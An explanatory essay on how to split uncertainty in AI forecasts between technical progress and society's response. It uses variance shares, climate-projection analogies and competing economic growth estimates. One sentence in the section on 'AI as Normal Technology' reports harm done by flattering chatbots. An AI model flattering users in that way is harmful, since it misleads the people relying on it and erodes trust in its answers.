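# Is society's response or technical progress the larger unknown in AI forecasts?

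## What would it mean for one uncertainty to dominate AI forecasts?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of what AI systems will be able to do, when, and how they will affect economies, jobs and human safety. AI researchers, economists, investors and professional forecasters make widely different predictions. Some expect machines to outperform people at nearly every task within a few years and to transform the economy soon afterwards. Others accept most of the same evidence about AI systems but expect the change to take decades.

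Much of this spread comes from two unknowns. One is technical progress, meaning growth in what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses those abilities. The other is societal response, meaning what people, firms and governments do about AI. The two can't be compared directly, because a rate of improvement on technical tests and a vote in a legislature have no common unit. To say which uncertainty is larger, a forecaster has to pick an outcome that both affect and ask how much of the uncertainty about that outcome comes from each. The standard statistical measure of this is the variance share, and climate scientists have applied the same idea to a similar problem since at least 2009.

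### From what AI can do to what follows

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, divides the path from an AI system to its effects on the world into three stages. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment begins when widely used products and workflows include the capability. Transformation begins when its effects on productivity, labour markets or national security become large enough to measure.

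When an AI system in a laboratory first settles insurance claims as well as an experienced claims handler, the capability exists but nothing else has changed. Insurers then have to buy the system, connect it to their records, decide who answers for its mistakes, and retrain or dismiss staff. Premiums, wages or the number of claims handlers will change only after many insurers have done this, and statisticians may need a few more years to detect the change.

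Societal response has three parts. Adoption is the use of a technology by people and firms. Economists call a technology's spread over time diffusion, and the time between its invention and its use in a given place the adoption lag. Regulation is the rules that governments make and courts enforce. A state might require a human signature on every refused claim, or ban the product outright. Public reaction is what people do about a technology besides using or regulating it, such as distrusting it, striking over it or voting against politicians who favour it.

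These parts overlap, since angry customers can bring about new laws and new laws can stop firms from buying. Some are probably easier to predict than others. Adoption is the sum of many separate decisions, so individual surprises tend to cancel out. A ban is a single decision by a few people, and one bad accident can prompt it. Society can also affect research itself. Sarma and colleagues list public backlash and regulatory intervention among the conditions that could bring on another "AI winter", a period in which research slows down, along with technical plateaus, shortages of computing power and tight credit.

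How long the stages take is also uncertain. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains from electric power in American factories came two to four decades after it was first adopted, while ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. ChatGPT's growth shows how fast people can start using a product, and the factories show how long an industry can take to get much out of one. A technology could easily spread quickly but raise productivity slowly. So, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045 may both be right.

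### What forecasters predict, and how

Most AI forecasts concern one of four kinds of outcome. Growth forecasts give the yearly percentage change in a country's output. Employment forecasts give the unemployment rate, or the share of adults who have or want a job. Capability forecasts give the date by which an AI system will be able to do a stated thing. Catastrophe forecasts give the probability that, before a stated year, AI will cause death on a vast scale or a permanent loss of human control.

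An outcome's place on the chain limits which unknowns can affect it. Whether insurers buy the claims system does not directly affect when a laboratory first builds it, though sales may pay for later research. Growth lies at the far end, so it depends on both technical progress and every part of society's response. Catastrophe is harder to place, because a dangerous system might do harm before anyone has deployed it widely.

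The wording of survey questions can also produce differences that look like findings. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of the full automation of labour only by 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap in one place to the economic deployment that automating all labour would need, and in another to how the survey framed its questions. The framing explanation is better, because both questions told respondents to consider feasibility and leave adoption aside, so the gap doesn't measure how slowly society would adopt the technology.

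Such surveys are a form of expert elicitation, in which researchers ask selected experts for probabilities or quantities by a set procedure with fixed wording. They often ask for a range or for several probabilities, so that each expert reports how sure they are as well as what they expect. The weakness is that AI experts have no track record of predicting events that have never happened.

Superforecasters are people, mostly generalists, who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, where organisers score many forecasts on questions with clear answers. Their record comes largely from questions that resolve within months or a few years, so it is unclear how much of their skill carries over to a question about 2050.

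A conditional forecast assumes that some other event happens. For example, a researcher might ask how fast the economy will grow if AI progress is rapid, and separately how likely rapid progress is. Together, the answers should match the overall forecast. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 20% probability, and who expects growth of 5% with it and 2% without it, should expect 2.6% overall (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2). Conditional forecasts are the main tool for separating the two unknowns, since they hold technical progress fixed while the forecaster considers everything else. They do not quite isolate its effect, because a world with rapid progress probably also has more investment and a more permissive government, and a careful forecaster will include those in the estimate.

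A scenario is a description of a possible future, such as "AI surpasses people at most office work by 2030". Planners use scenarios to test whether their plans would hold up, and survey researchers use them as the condition in a conditional forecast. A scenario is not a prediction, and it has no probability until somebody assigns it one.

### The variance share

Let Y be the outcome, for instance a country's output in 2040, and let X be one of the things that influence it, for instance what AI systems can do by then. A forecaster is unsure about both. The variance of a quantity, written Var, measures how widely its possible values scatter: it is the average squared distance from the mean. The variance share of X is

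**Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)**

The denominator, Var(Y), measures the total spread in the forecaster's beliefs about the outcome. In the numerator, E[Y|X] is the value of Y the forecaster would expect after learning X, averaging over everything still unknown. This expected value depends on what X turns out to be, so it has its own variance. The numerator is large if learning X would change the expected value a lot, and close to zero if the forecaster would expect much the same Y whatever X turned out to be.

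The measure comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of how each uncertain input to a model contributes to the uncertainty of its result. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2022), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, put it in plain language as the fraction by which the variance of Y would fall, on average, if one could fix X. They derive this reading from an identity that holds for any X and Y:

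**Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)] = Var(Y)**

The second term is the variance in Y that would remain after learning X, averaged over the values X might take. The two terms add up to the total variance, so X's share is the part that learning X would remove on average. Learning X can never increase the variance on average, but particular news about X can leave the forecaster less sure about Y than before.

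When several factors influence an outcome, their separate shares of the variance usually do not add up to one. The rest comes from interactions, which belong to two or more factors jointly. Two factors have one interaction term, but ten have 45 for the pairs alone and 1,023 terms in all, so analysts seldom list them. Instead, alongside each factor's own share, they often report its total effect, which is that share plus every interaction the factor takes part in. The total effect equals the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if every other factor were known. The same two measures appear in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026).

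A claim that one factor dominates could rest on either measure, and the two can give different impressions. The result also depends on how the analyst groups the factors. Adoption, regulation and public reaction surely interact, and grouping them as "societal response" counts all of those interactions in society's share. Someone with the same beliefs who compared technical progress with adoption alone would get a smaller share for society.

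### A worked example

Suppose AI has an effect of size 100 if it is capable of something and society takes it up, and no effect otherwise. Suppose also that a forecaster gives each condition a probability of 1/2 and believes they are independent, so learning about one would not change the forecaster's probability for the other.

An effect of 100 occurs in one of four equally likely cases, so the expected effect is 25. The variance is the average squared distance from that value, (75² + 3 × 25²) / 4 = 1,875.

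If the forecaster learns that AI is capable, the expected effect rises to 50, because only uptake remains in doubt, and if AI turns out not to be capable, the expected effect falls to zero. These two values are equally likely and each lies 25 from their mean, so their variance is 625, which is one third of the total variance of 1,875. By the same calculation, uptake also accounts for one third. The remaining third is interaction, which arises because whether society would take up a technology makes no difference if the technology does not exist.

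Next, suppose the forecaster sees a run of impressive results and raises the probability of capability to 0.9, while the probability of uptake stays at 1/2. The expected effect is now 45 and the variance 2,475. Learning about capability would move the expectation to either 50 or zero, with zero now improbable, so it accounts for a variance of only 225, or 9% of the total. Learning about uptake would move the expectation to either 90 or zero with equal probability, which accounts for 2,025, or 82%. The interaction between the two accounts for the other 9%.

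Society's share rose from 33% to 82% between the two calculations only because the forecaster's beliefs about the technology changed. The forecaster learned nothing about firms, laws or voters.

In general, if c is the probability of capability and u the probability of uptake, capability's share of the variance is u(1 − c) / (1 − cu), uptake's share is c(1 − u) / (1 − cu), and the interaction's share is (1 − c)(1 − u) / (1 − cu). The size of the effect cancels out.

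| Probability of capability | Probability of uptake | Share of capability | Share of uptake | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9% | 9% | 82% |

In the last row, the outcome needs two unlikely things to happen together, so almost all of the variance comes from their interaction and neither factor dominates in any useful sense. It would be unsurprising to learn that one of the conditions had failed, and the outcome would still be improbable if that condition had been met.

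The example also shows that news can increase uncertainty. At even odds the variance is 1,875. If the forecaster learned for certain that AI was capable, the variance would rise to 2,500, because an unlikely effect would become as likely as not. Steady technical success can therefore make the economy's future harder to predict, at least until society's response becomes clearer.

### What the shares depend on

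Variance shares describe someone's beliefs at a certain date, so they have no fixed value and can go out of date quickly. Sarma and colleagues report results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts by the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2025, a quarter of its experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, by 2040 at about 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less. A solution by AI settles that question, and any forecast whose spread came partly from it loses that part of its spread. The other unknowns then make up a larger share of the variance without becoming any more uncertain themselves.

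The shares depend on the outcome being forecast as much as on the date. For the question "will AI be capable of this?", capability has a share of 100% by construction, whatever one believes about society. The shares also depend on how the causes combine. If capability and uptake each contributed 50 without needing the other, then probabilities of 0.9 for capability and 1/2 for uptake would give capability 26% and uptake 74%, with no interaction. The shares above were 9% for capability, 82% for uptake and 9% for their interaction.

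Which uncertainty is larger also depends on the time horizon. Over the next three years, forecasters may have a fair idea of what AI will be able to do, because much of it exists already, but very little idea how many firms will have reorganised around it, much as in the second row of the table. Over forty years the position could reverse, as in the third row, because firms would have had ample time to adopt anything useful and the open question would be how far the technology had advanced. Society's response could still be the larger unknown, though, if forty years is long enough for a political upheaval and technical progress has reached a ceiling by then. Forecasters who estimate a variance share need to state which of these cases they assume, since the estimate can't show which is right.

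Uncertainty, the spread within one forecaster's beliefs, is also different from disagreement, which is the difference between forecasters. Suppose Ana gives capability a probability of 0.9 and uptake 0.5, while Ben gives both 0.5. Ana expects an effect of 45 and Ben expects 25. They disagree only about capability, yet 82% of Ana's own variance comes from uptake, so if she could have one question answered, it should be about society. A researcher who considered the two equally credible and pooled their beliefs would get a total variance of 2,275, of which only 100, about 4%, comes from the difference between Ana and Ben.

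A survey can find that experts disagree mainly about one question while each of them is mainly unsure about another. Experts can also agree and still be uncertain. If every expert gave uptake a probability of exactly 1/2, they would agree perfectly and be as uncertain as possible about whether it would happen. Reports of expert opinion often confuse disagreement with uncertainty, and much of the evidence on which unknown is larger is evidence about disagreement.

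Finally, a large variance share does not mean great causal importance. If the probability of capability in the example rose to 1, its share would drop to zero because it would no longer be uncertain, but there would still be no effect without it. So even if society accounts for most of the uncertainty, it does not follow that society matters more than the technology, whose share may be small only because we are nearly certain about it. A large share also does not show that an unknown is worth studying. That depends on whether research could reduce the uncertainty and whether a decision would change as a result, which is measured separately by the value of information.

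### How climate scientists split their projections

Climate scientists faced a similar question well before AI forecasters did. The world's temperature in 2060 depends partly on how the climate behaves and partly on how much people choose to emit. A government funding climate research would want to know how much of the uncertainty that research could remove.

*The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) divides the spread in temperature projections into three sources. Natural variability is how much the climate would fluctuate without any outside influence. Model uncertainty arises because climate models project different amounts of warming from the same greenhouse gases. Scenario uncertainty arises because nobody knows future human emissions.

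They took 15 global climate models, each run under high, medium and low emissions paths, and fitted a smooth curve to each of the 45 resulting projections of the twenty-first century. They counted a projection's deviations from its own curve as natural variability, the differences between the models' curves under a single emissions path as model uncertainty, and the differences between the average curves for the three paths as scenario uncertainty. Assuming that these sources did not interact, they added the three variances and calculated each one's fraction of the total for every decade ahead.

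The fractions change greatly with lead time, the time between the forecast and the date it concerns. For the coming decade, natural variability made up 40–60% of the total in most regions. For the fourth decade ahead, model uncertainty was the largest source over almost all of the globe. By the ninth decade, emissions were the largest source over much of the globe, although model uncertainty still led near the poles. At lead times under about 30 years, emissions, the human contribution, added very little to the variance.

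That last result shows how a factor can cause an outcome but add little to the variance in forecasts of it. Human emissions drive the warming in all of these projections, but they add little to the near-term spread because the emissions paths have not yet had time to separate and the climate responds to them with a delay. Something similar could happen with AI if regulators behaved much alike in every plausible future for a few years and very differently after that.

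Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, tested the method. They used seven climate models, each run between 16 and 100 times from slightly different starting conditions, which separates chance fluctuation from a model's real response without a fitted curve. The older method held up well for global temperature, and the largest source of uncertainty followed the familiar sequence of natural variability, then model uncertainty, then emissions from about the middle of the century. For small regions, the older method's errors could reach half of the total uncertainty, because the curve fitting counted slow natural swings as differences between models. Unlike for temperature, emissions remained an unimportant source of uncertainty about rainfall in most places for the whole century.

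The answer also depended on the choice of models. Lehner and colleagues compared two successive generations from the international project that collects climate model results. Averaged over the globe, emissions accounted for 65% of the variance in local temperatures around 2050 with the older generation and 26% with the newer one. The share fell because the newer models' results differed more from one another and their emissions paths began to diverge nine years later, not because people had become more predictable.

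A deeper problem is that the emissions paths were what-if scenarios with no probabilities attached. Computing a variance across them requires weights, and equal weights treat an extreme future as being as likely as a moderate one. Sarofim, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, replaced the scenarios with 10,000 emissions paths drawn from an expert elicitation about population, economic growth and the associated emissions. They ran every path through 1,001 versions of a simple climate model. In these runs, emissions became the main source of uncertainty about radiative forcing, the extra heat that human activity traps, by the middle of the century. For temperature, uncertainty about the climate's response remained larger than uncertainty about emissions through 2100. The largest unknown differed between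 the two outcomes because temperature depends both on forcing and on how the climate responds to it, which adds further uncertainty.

Sarofim (2026), in *Certainties and Uncertainties*, redid the calculation with the spread measured from 2020, when the emissions paths diverge. Natural variability accounted for more than half of the variance for about the first 14 years, and emissions overtook the climate's response only after about 100 years. That is far later than the mid-century date Lehner and colleagues found, most likely because an expert elicitation gives the extreme paths little weight. About a week later, in *Simulations Revisited* (2026), Sarofim switched methods again and reported interaction as a separate share. The temperature results changed only modestly. For sea level the interactions were substantial, partly because the Antarctic ice sheet may have a tipping point that matters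 only if the world gets warm enough, the same "both conditions" structure as in the worked example.

Even so, Sarofim considers the emissions probabilities out of date, because renewable energy has improved faster than the experts expected when they answered more than four years earlier. The newest standard scenarios also cover a narrower range of emissions. Their highest path for this century is lower than in earlier sets, and their lowest no longer keeps warming under 1.5°C, according to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from IAMC, a consortium of modelling groups. Other things being equal, a narrower range of paths makes the human share of the uncertainty smaller.

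Hawkins and Sutton warned that their method measures the spread among projections, not how far the projections will be from the actual outcome. If all the models share a mistake, the spread will not show it. This warning applies with more force to AI. If a set of AI forecasters all overlooked the same political reaction, they would wrongly report a small uncertainty about society.

Climate forecasts can reasonably treat the climate's response and human emissions as roughly independent, because the physics of the atmosphere does not depend on who wins an election. This independence does not carry over to AI. More capable systems are likely to attract both more users and more regulation, and money from users pays for further research. The arithmetic of the shares relies on independence. If uptake always followed capability in the worked example, learning either one would completely reveal the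 outcome, so each would have a share of 100%, for a total of 200%.

Climate scientists also have dozens of models that they can check against a century of thermometer readings. Nobody has a comparable set of tested models that turn AI capabilities into growth or unemployment. Any split of the uncertainty in AI forecasts therefore has to be estimated from people's beliefs. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists and superforecasters for forecasts under different speeds of AI progress.

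## Why do some forecasters put technical progress first and others society's response?

Forecasters who put technical progress first expect large economic effects soon after AI can do most kinds of work, so they mainly try to predict AI's capabilities. Others think that organisations, rules and habits will determine how quickly those effects arrive, however good the technology gets. People in both groups have estimated how much AI will add to economic growth, and their calculations are the best guide to why they disagree.

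### Two clusters of growth forecasts

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collected 14 forecasts of how much AI would add to annual growth. Ten are between 0.07 and 1.5 percentage points, and two are between 2.5 and 2.8. The other two are 18 points, from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30 points, from the research organisation Epoch AI. The forecasts use slightly different measures, such as output per hour in one country or total output worldwide, but this could not explain such a wide range. Cunningham says most economists expect 0.1 to 1.5 points a year, while most AI insiders expect 3 to 30. He concludes that the two groups disagree about the AI and not about the economics.

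There is good evidence that forecasts differ partly because they make different assumptions about technical progress. Cunningham complains in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025) that most academic forecasts assume no growth in capabilities. They estimate what would happen if firms made more use of existing systems, which gives a small economic effect whatever they assume about firms. Korinek and Suh keep a single economic model and vary what AI can do. If machines can perform every task within 20 years, growth in their model rises about tenfold, to 18% a year. The model produces this increase without any change to its assumptions about society.

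Some forecasters expect very capable AI but small economic effects. Cunningham reports that in October 2025 forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected rapid AI progress but fairly flat economic variables, and that asset prices gave little sign of an approaching boom. He suggests that the flat forecasts could come from averaging over people who disagree about AI progress. That may be part of the explanation, but respondents to the survey by Karger and colleagues also expected substantial AI advances and modest economic growth.

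The modest forecasts also differ among themselves, and adoption matters a good deal to those differences. The bank Goldman Sachs expects about 1.5 points a year over the ten years that follow widespread adoption, so its forecast begins after the main social question has been settled. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, expects 0.4 to 1.3 points in the United States and Britain and up to half less in several other large economies, partly because it assumes slower adoption there. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that regulation could cut Europe's gains by more than 30% if it halved AI's usefulness in the tasks the rules cover.

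AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) divides the dispute into three questions: which tasks AI can do, how quickly institutions can absorb it, and whether it can automate research. Korinek and the economist Daron Acemoglu disagree widely on the first, as do Goldman Sachs and the OECD on the second. The commentary calls the gap between Acemoglu's 0.71% and Korinek's 18% 25-fold, but 0.71% is a ten-year total and 18% is an annual rate, so the gap in annual terms is about 250-fold.

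### Acemoglu's calculation

The lowest forecast in the collection is also the easiest to break into its components. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result from growth accounting. Under the theorem, when part of production gets cheaper, total factor productivity rises by roughly the percentage saving times that part's share of the economy. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. If a tenth of all production became 20% cheaper, productivity would rise by about 2%.

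Acemoglu takes from earlier research that AI could help with about 20% of tasks in the American economy (economists call these tasks "exposed") and that automating 23% of the exposed tasks would be profitable within ten years. Together, these figures imply that 4.6% of all tasks would be profitable to automate. In the experiments he uses, AI tools cut labour costs by 27% on average. Labour is a little over half of a task's cost on his figures, so the total saving on each task is about 15%. The gain over ten years is then 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.154, or 0.71%, about 0.07% a year.

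He thinks even this is probably too high. The experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, with clear steps and results anyone can check. Many of the remaining tasks, such as diagnosing a persistent cough, depend on context and have no quick test of success. Allowing for these lowers his estimate to less than 0.53%.

The effect of changing one input at a time is easy to calculate:

| Tasks exposed | Exposed tasks automated | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years |
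|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 100% | 15% | 3.1% |
| 100% | 23% | 15% | 3.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 15% | 15% |

Full uptake of the exposed tasks and full exposure at the original uptake have nearly the same effect, each adding less than 0.4 points a year. Together they add about 1.4 points a year. Roughly two thirds of the increase from 0.7% to 15% appears only when both inputs change, because the formula multiplies them. The same pattern appears in the worked example of capability and uptake.

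Even with both inputs at their maximum, the result is far below what AI insiders expect. To reach 3 points a year or more, AI would have to make tasks much more than 15% cheaper, or affect growth in a way the formula leaves out.

Exposure is a technical input, though a dated one, because it comes from a 2023 study of what language models could help with at the time. The cost saving is also mostly technical, although a badly run firm will get less from the same tool. The 23% is harder to classify. It comes from research by Maja Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision, software that interprets images, and it reflects whether automation would pay for itself. Cheaper AI would raise it even if attitudes and laws stayed the same. Yet the IMF's economists use the same 23% in their version of the calculation and call it the adoption rate. Anyone using these papers to divide the uncertainty between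 technology and society would have to decide for themselves where that number belongs.

Other economists have put different numbers into much the same formula. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel read the evidence on each input differently and got a median of 0.68 points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's result. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek reasoned in 2023 that if AI made cognitive workers 30% more productive, and cognitive work is 60% of the economy, output would rise by 18%. They did not discount for incomplete uptake. Their total is 25 times Acemoglu's ten-year total, the result of differences of about 3 times in the share of work affected, 4.3 times in uptake and 2 times in the size of the gain, multiplied together. Uptake is the biggest single difference between these two forecasts, which counts against Cunningham's conclusion, though the two mainly technical inputs together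 account for slightly more.

The formula omits new products, better quality and, most importantly, AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* concentrates on research, arguing that even a mild change, such as more fields making discoveries with computing power instead of researchers' time, could double productivity growth. Acemoglu dismisses the possibility in a sentence. Faster research raises the rate at which output grows, an effect that compounds for as long as it lasts, whereas making a task cheaper raises output only once. Baily and his co-authors included a version of this in their most optimistic projection, adding one percentage point to annual growth on top of the 18%, which nearly doubles output over 20 years.

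### Epoch's growth model

Epoch AI built a model that allows for these compounding effects. *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, has three linked parts. In the first, investment in chips and software research produces "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The second converts effective compute into the fraction of work tasks that AI can perform and the number of digital workers available for each. In the third, people, machines and AI produce economic output, some of which is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

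The loop can produce very fast growth because firms can add AI workers far more quickly than a country can raise and educate people. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the model's default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI to do about 50–70% of tasks.

Potlogea and Ho then tried to slow growth in the model. They let AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, made investors unsure how much work AI would ever be able to do, and assumed that people who lost a task to AI could not move to another. With all three changes, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Afterwards, they thought that bottlenecks matter less than they had expected, and that it is hard to defend great confidence in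 either explosive growth or its impossibility.

However, the results provide little evidence about the importance of uptake, because the model has no adoption lag. A task counts as automated once AI can do it, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. GATE acknowledges that critics have pointed out this omission. It is best read as a forecast of growth if society used every new AI ability immediately.

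The model's default settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The model also put the ideal investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. They aren't sure why the gap is so large. Their possible explanations include social ones, such as investors' conformism and fear of future regulation or punitive taxes, and a technical one, doubts about the cost of automating physical work. Ege Erdil, another of the model's developers, does not personally expect 30% growth over the coming decade either.

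### The weakest links

Sceptics of rapid growth often point to the work that AI cannot do. An essay on the blog survival8 (2026) compares the economy to a chain of twenty links. Making seventeen of them much stronger barely strengthens the chain, because three weak ones remain. The essayist's computer has about a hundred million times as many transistors as machines of the 1970s, but the essayist is not a hundred million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide which questions to ask and which data to use.

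How much this matters depends on how well abundance in some tasks can make up for scarcity in others. Models like GATE represent this by a number, ρ (rho), which is below zero when tasks hold one another back and falls further as they do so more severely. Take a simplified economy in which people do all the work and spread their time evenly over the tasks. AI then makes a fraction *f* of the tasks free and unlimited. If the people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, output grows by a factor of

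**(1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)**

and if they drop out of work instead, it grows by (1 − f)^(1/ρ). In a perfect chain, where output depends entirely on the scarcest task, 1/ρ shrinks to zero. The table compares that extreme with GATE's default of ρ = −0.65.

| Tasks automated | GATE's ρ, workers move | GATE's ρ, workers drop out | Perfect chain, workers move | Perfect chain, workers drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
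| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times | no gain |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times | 2 times | no gain |
| 85% | 123 times | 19 times | 6.7 times | no gain |

Seventeen links out of twenty is 85%. The blog's conclusion holds exactly only in the last column. If the people freed from seventeen links can reinforce the other three, even a perfect chain becomes nearly seven times as strong, and with GATE's default the gain is far larger. These gains are upper limits, because no real AI supplies unlimited free labor. They still help to explain GATE's speed, since a 2.5-fold increase spread over five years is about 20% a year.

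The value of ρ is a fact about production, not about what AI can do or what voters and managers choose, so it doesn't fit neatly into a split between technology and society. Cunningham's claim that the camps agree about the economics therefore seems too strong. Whether displaced workers can move is at least partly a social question, involving retraining, licences and wages, and it changes the result in the table several-fold.

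A related effect is Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol. When some industries become much more productive and others do not, the slow ones take up a growing share of spending. If AI transformed manufacturing and software but barely changed health care and teaching, the economy would shift towards health care and teaching, and overall productivity growth would stay low. This would happen whether the slow industries lacked suitable AI or had it but could not use it. Forecasters in both camps can therefore accept the argument and still disagree about which unknown matters more.

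### Methods, applications and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that society sets the pace. They use "normal" for technologies like electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades without escaping human control.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates three kinds of progress that forecasters often treat as one. Methods are general techniques, such as large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Applications are products that people can use for a particular purpose. Adoption comes last, and may require firms, norms and laws to adjust as it spreads. A new method can arrive within months and still need years of work before it becomes a dependable product. Narayanan's slides of the same title use the example of programming, where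 the language model is the method and a code editor built on it is the product.

Their first reason for expecting slow diffusion is safety. They reviewed about 50 applications in which organisations make decisions using predictions about individuals, such as who might commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models are harder to test for every situation in which they will be used. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which could not help doctors who had not yet noticed the disease.

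Outside such high-stakes work, they argue, organisations still change slowly. One study found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI (systems that produce text or images) by August 2024, but most used it rarely, so it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Organisations also have to learn how to reorganise work around the software, which has historically taken decades.

The outside world also limits how fast developers can learn. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and feedback, but this took more than two decades because a car that makes mistakes on real roads can kill people. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and privacy rules can stop firms from sharing the records they have. AI developers may have to repeat the learning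 in each sector.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust the tests forecasters use to measure technical progress. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam tests recall of law far more than the judgement a lawyer needs to prepare a case. They think the tasks that are easiest to test are the least like professional work. If so, a forecaster who predicts economic growth by extrapolating test scores will overstate technical progress, even if they are right about society's response.

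Their boldest claim is that all of this holds even if someone could speed up progress in methods without limit. Taken literally, this means that knowing exactly how fast methods will improve would hardly change a forecast of AI's economic effects, so technical progress would account for almost none of the uncertainty.

Slow diffusion doesn't necessarily make society's response a large source of uncertainty. If diffusion reliably took forty years, society would be the bottleneck but add little uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor present slow diffusion as their median expectation without attaching probabilities, so they leave open how uncertain they are. Their reasons for treating society as unpredictable concern what effects AI will have more than how fast they will arrive. In their newsletter, also named AI as Normal Technology, they note that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots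 surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not materialised. They think such effects arise from the interaction of people and technology and can't be predicted from the technology alone. Someone can consistently expect change to be slow and its direction to be hard to foresee.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research, answered in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. It expects the resulting systems to be so capable that present-day estimates of what AI can't do will be irrelevant, and that technical progress will therefore remove the bottlenecks.

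The group thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital needs contracts, committees and training to buy a sepsis predictor, but a doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can open a chatbot. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Earlier predictive tools needed specialists to install them, while a system that people can talk to fits into existing work much as an assistant would.

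These figures count users and the 0.5–3.5% counts hours, so they don't contradict each other. The AI Futures Project objects that time is a poor measure of importance, since a few minutes with a chatbot could decide a government policy. That is a fair point about influence, but a weaker one about economic growth, which depends on how much work gets done across the whole economy. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot, for example, still has to treat the patient.

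The more important part of the reply is that the decisive users in the group's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few rules and know the technology better than anyone, so little prevents them from using each new system to build the next. The group calls the result an intelligence explosion, and it could happen while most hospitals and schools carried on as before. Adoption by the rest of the economy therefore matters little to a forecast of how capable AI becomes.

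Growth, though, does eventually require the rest of the economy to change. The AI Futures Project's argument then rests on highly capable AI overcoming the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI could do this, because they expect it to have little advantage over trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interest. The group sees no reason why persuasive ability should be limited to the human level. Neither side has much direct evidence about what a system far more capable than today's could persuade an institution to do. The group also concedes that industrial uses face higher barriers, particularly where they require robots and refitted factories.

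### Is slow adoption a social fact or a technical one?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel attributes the slow uptake of AI to the technology rather than to society. He has called the appeal to slow diffusion "cope", a comforting excuse for the fact that existing models lack abilities that firms need. He thinks people are valuable at work largely because they learn on the job, by picking up context, noticing their own mistakes and improving with practice, and that language models do this poorly. He still expects human-level systems within a decade or two.

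Patel supports this view with a comparison he credits to the AI researcher Steven Byrnes. Skilled immigrants often start contributing to a new country's economy almost at once, without decades of institutional change. An AI that could do everything such a person can do, including learning how a workplace operates, should fit in about as easily. If AI doesn't, it lacks some ability that people have.

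The comparison is limited because immigrants arrive in a world already built for human workers, with contracts, professional licences and courts that can assign blame for a mistake. Even so, some wait a long time for permission to practise medicine or law, despite having the ability. A machine with the same skills would face the same obstacles and perhaps new ones. But most jobs require no licence, and for those Byrnes's argument is strong.

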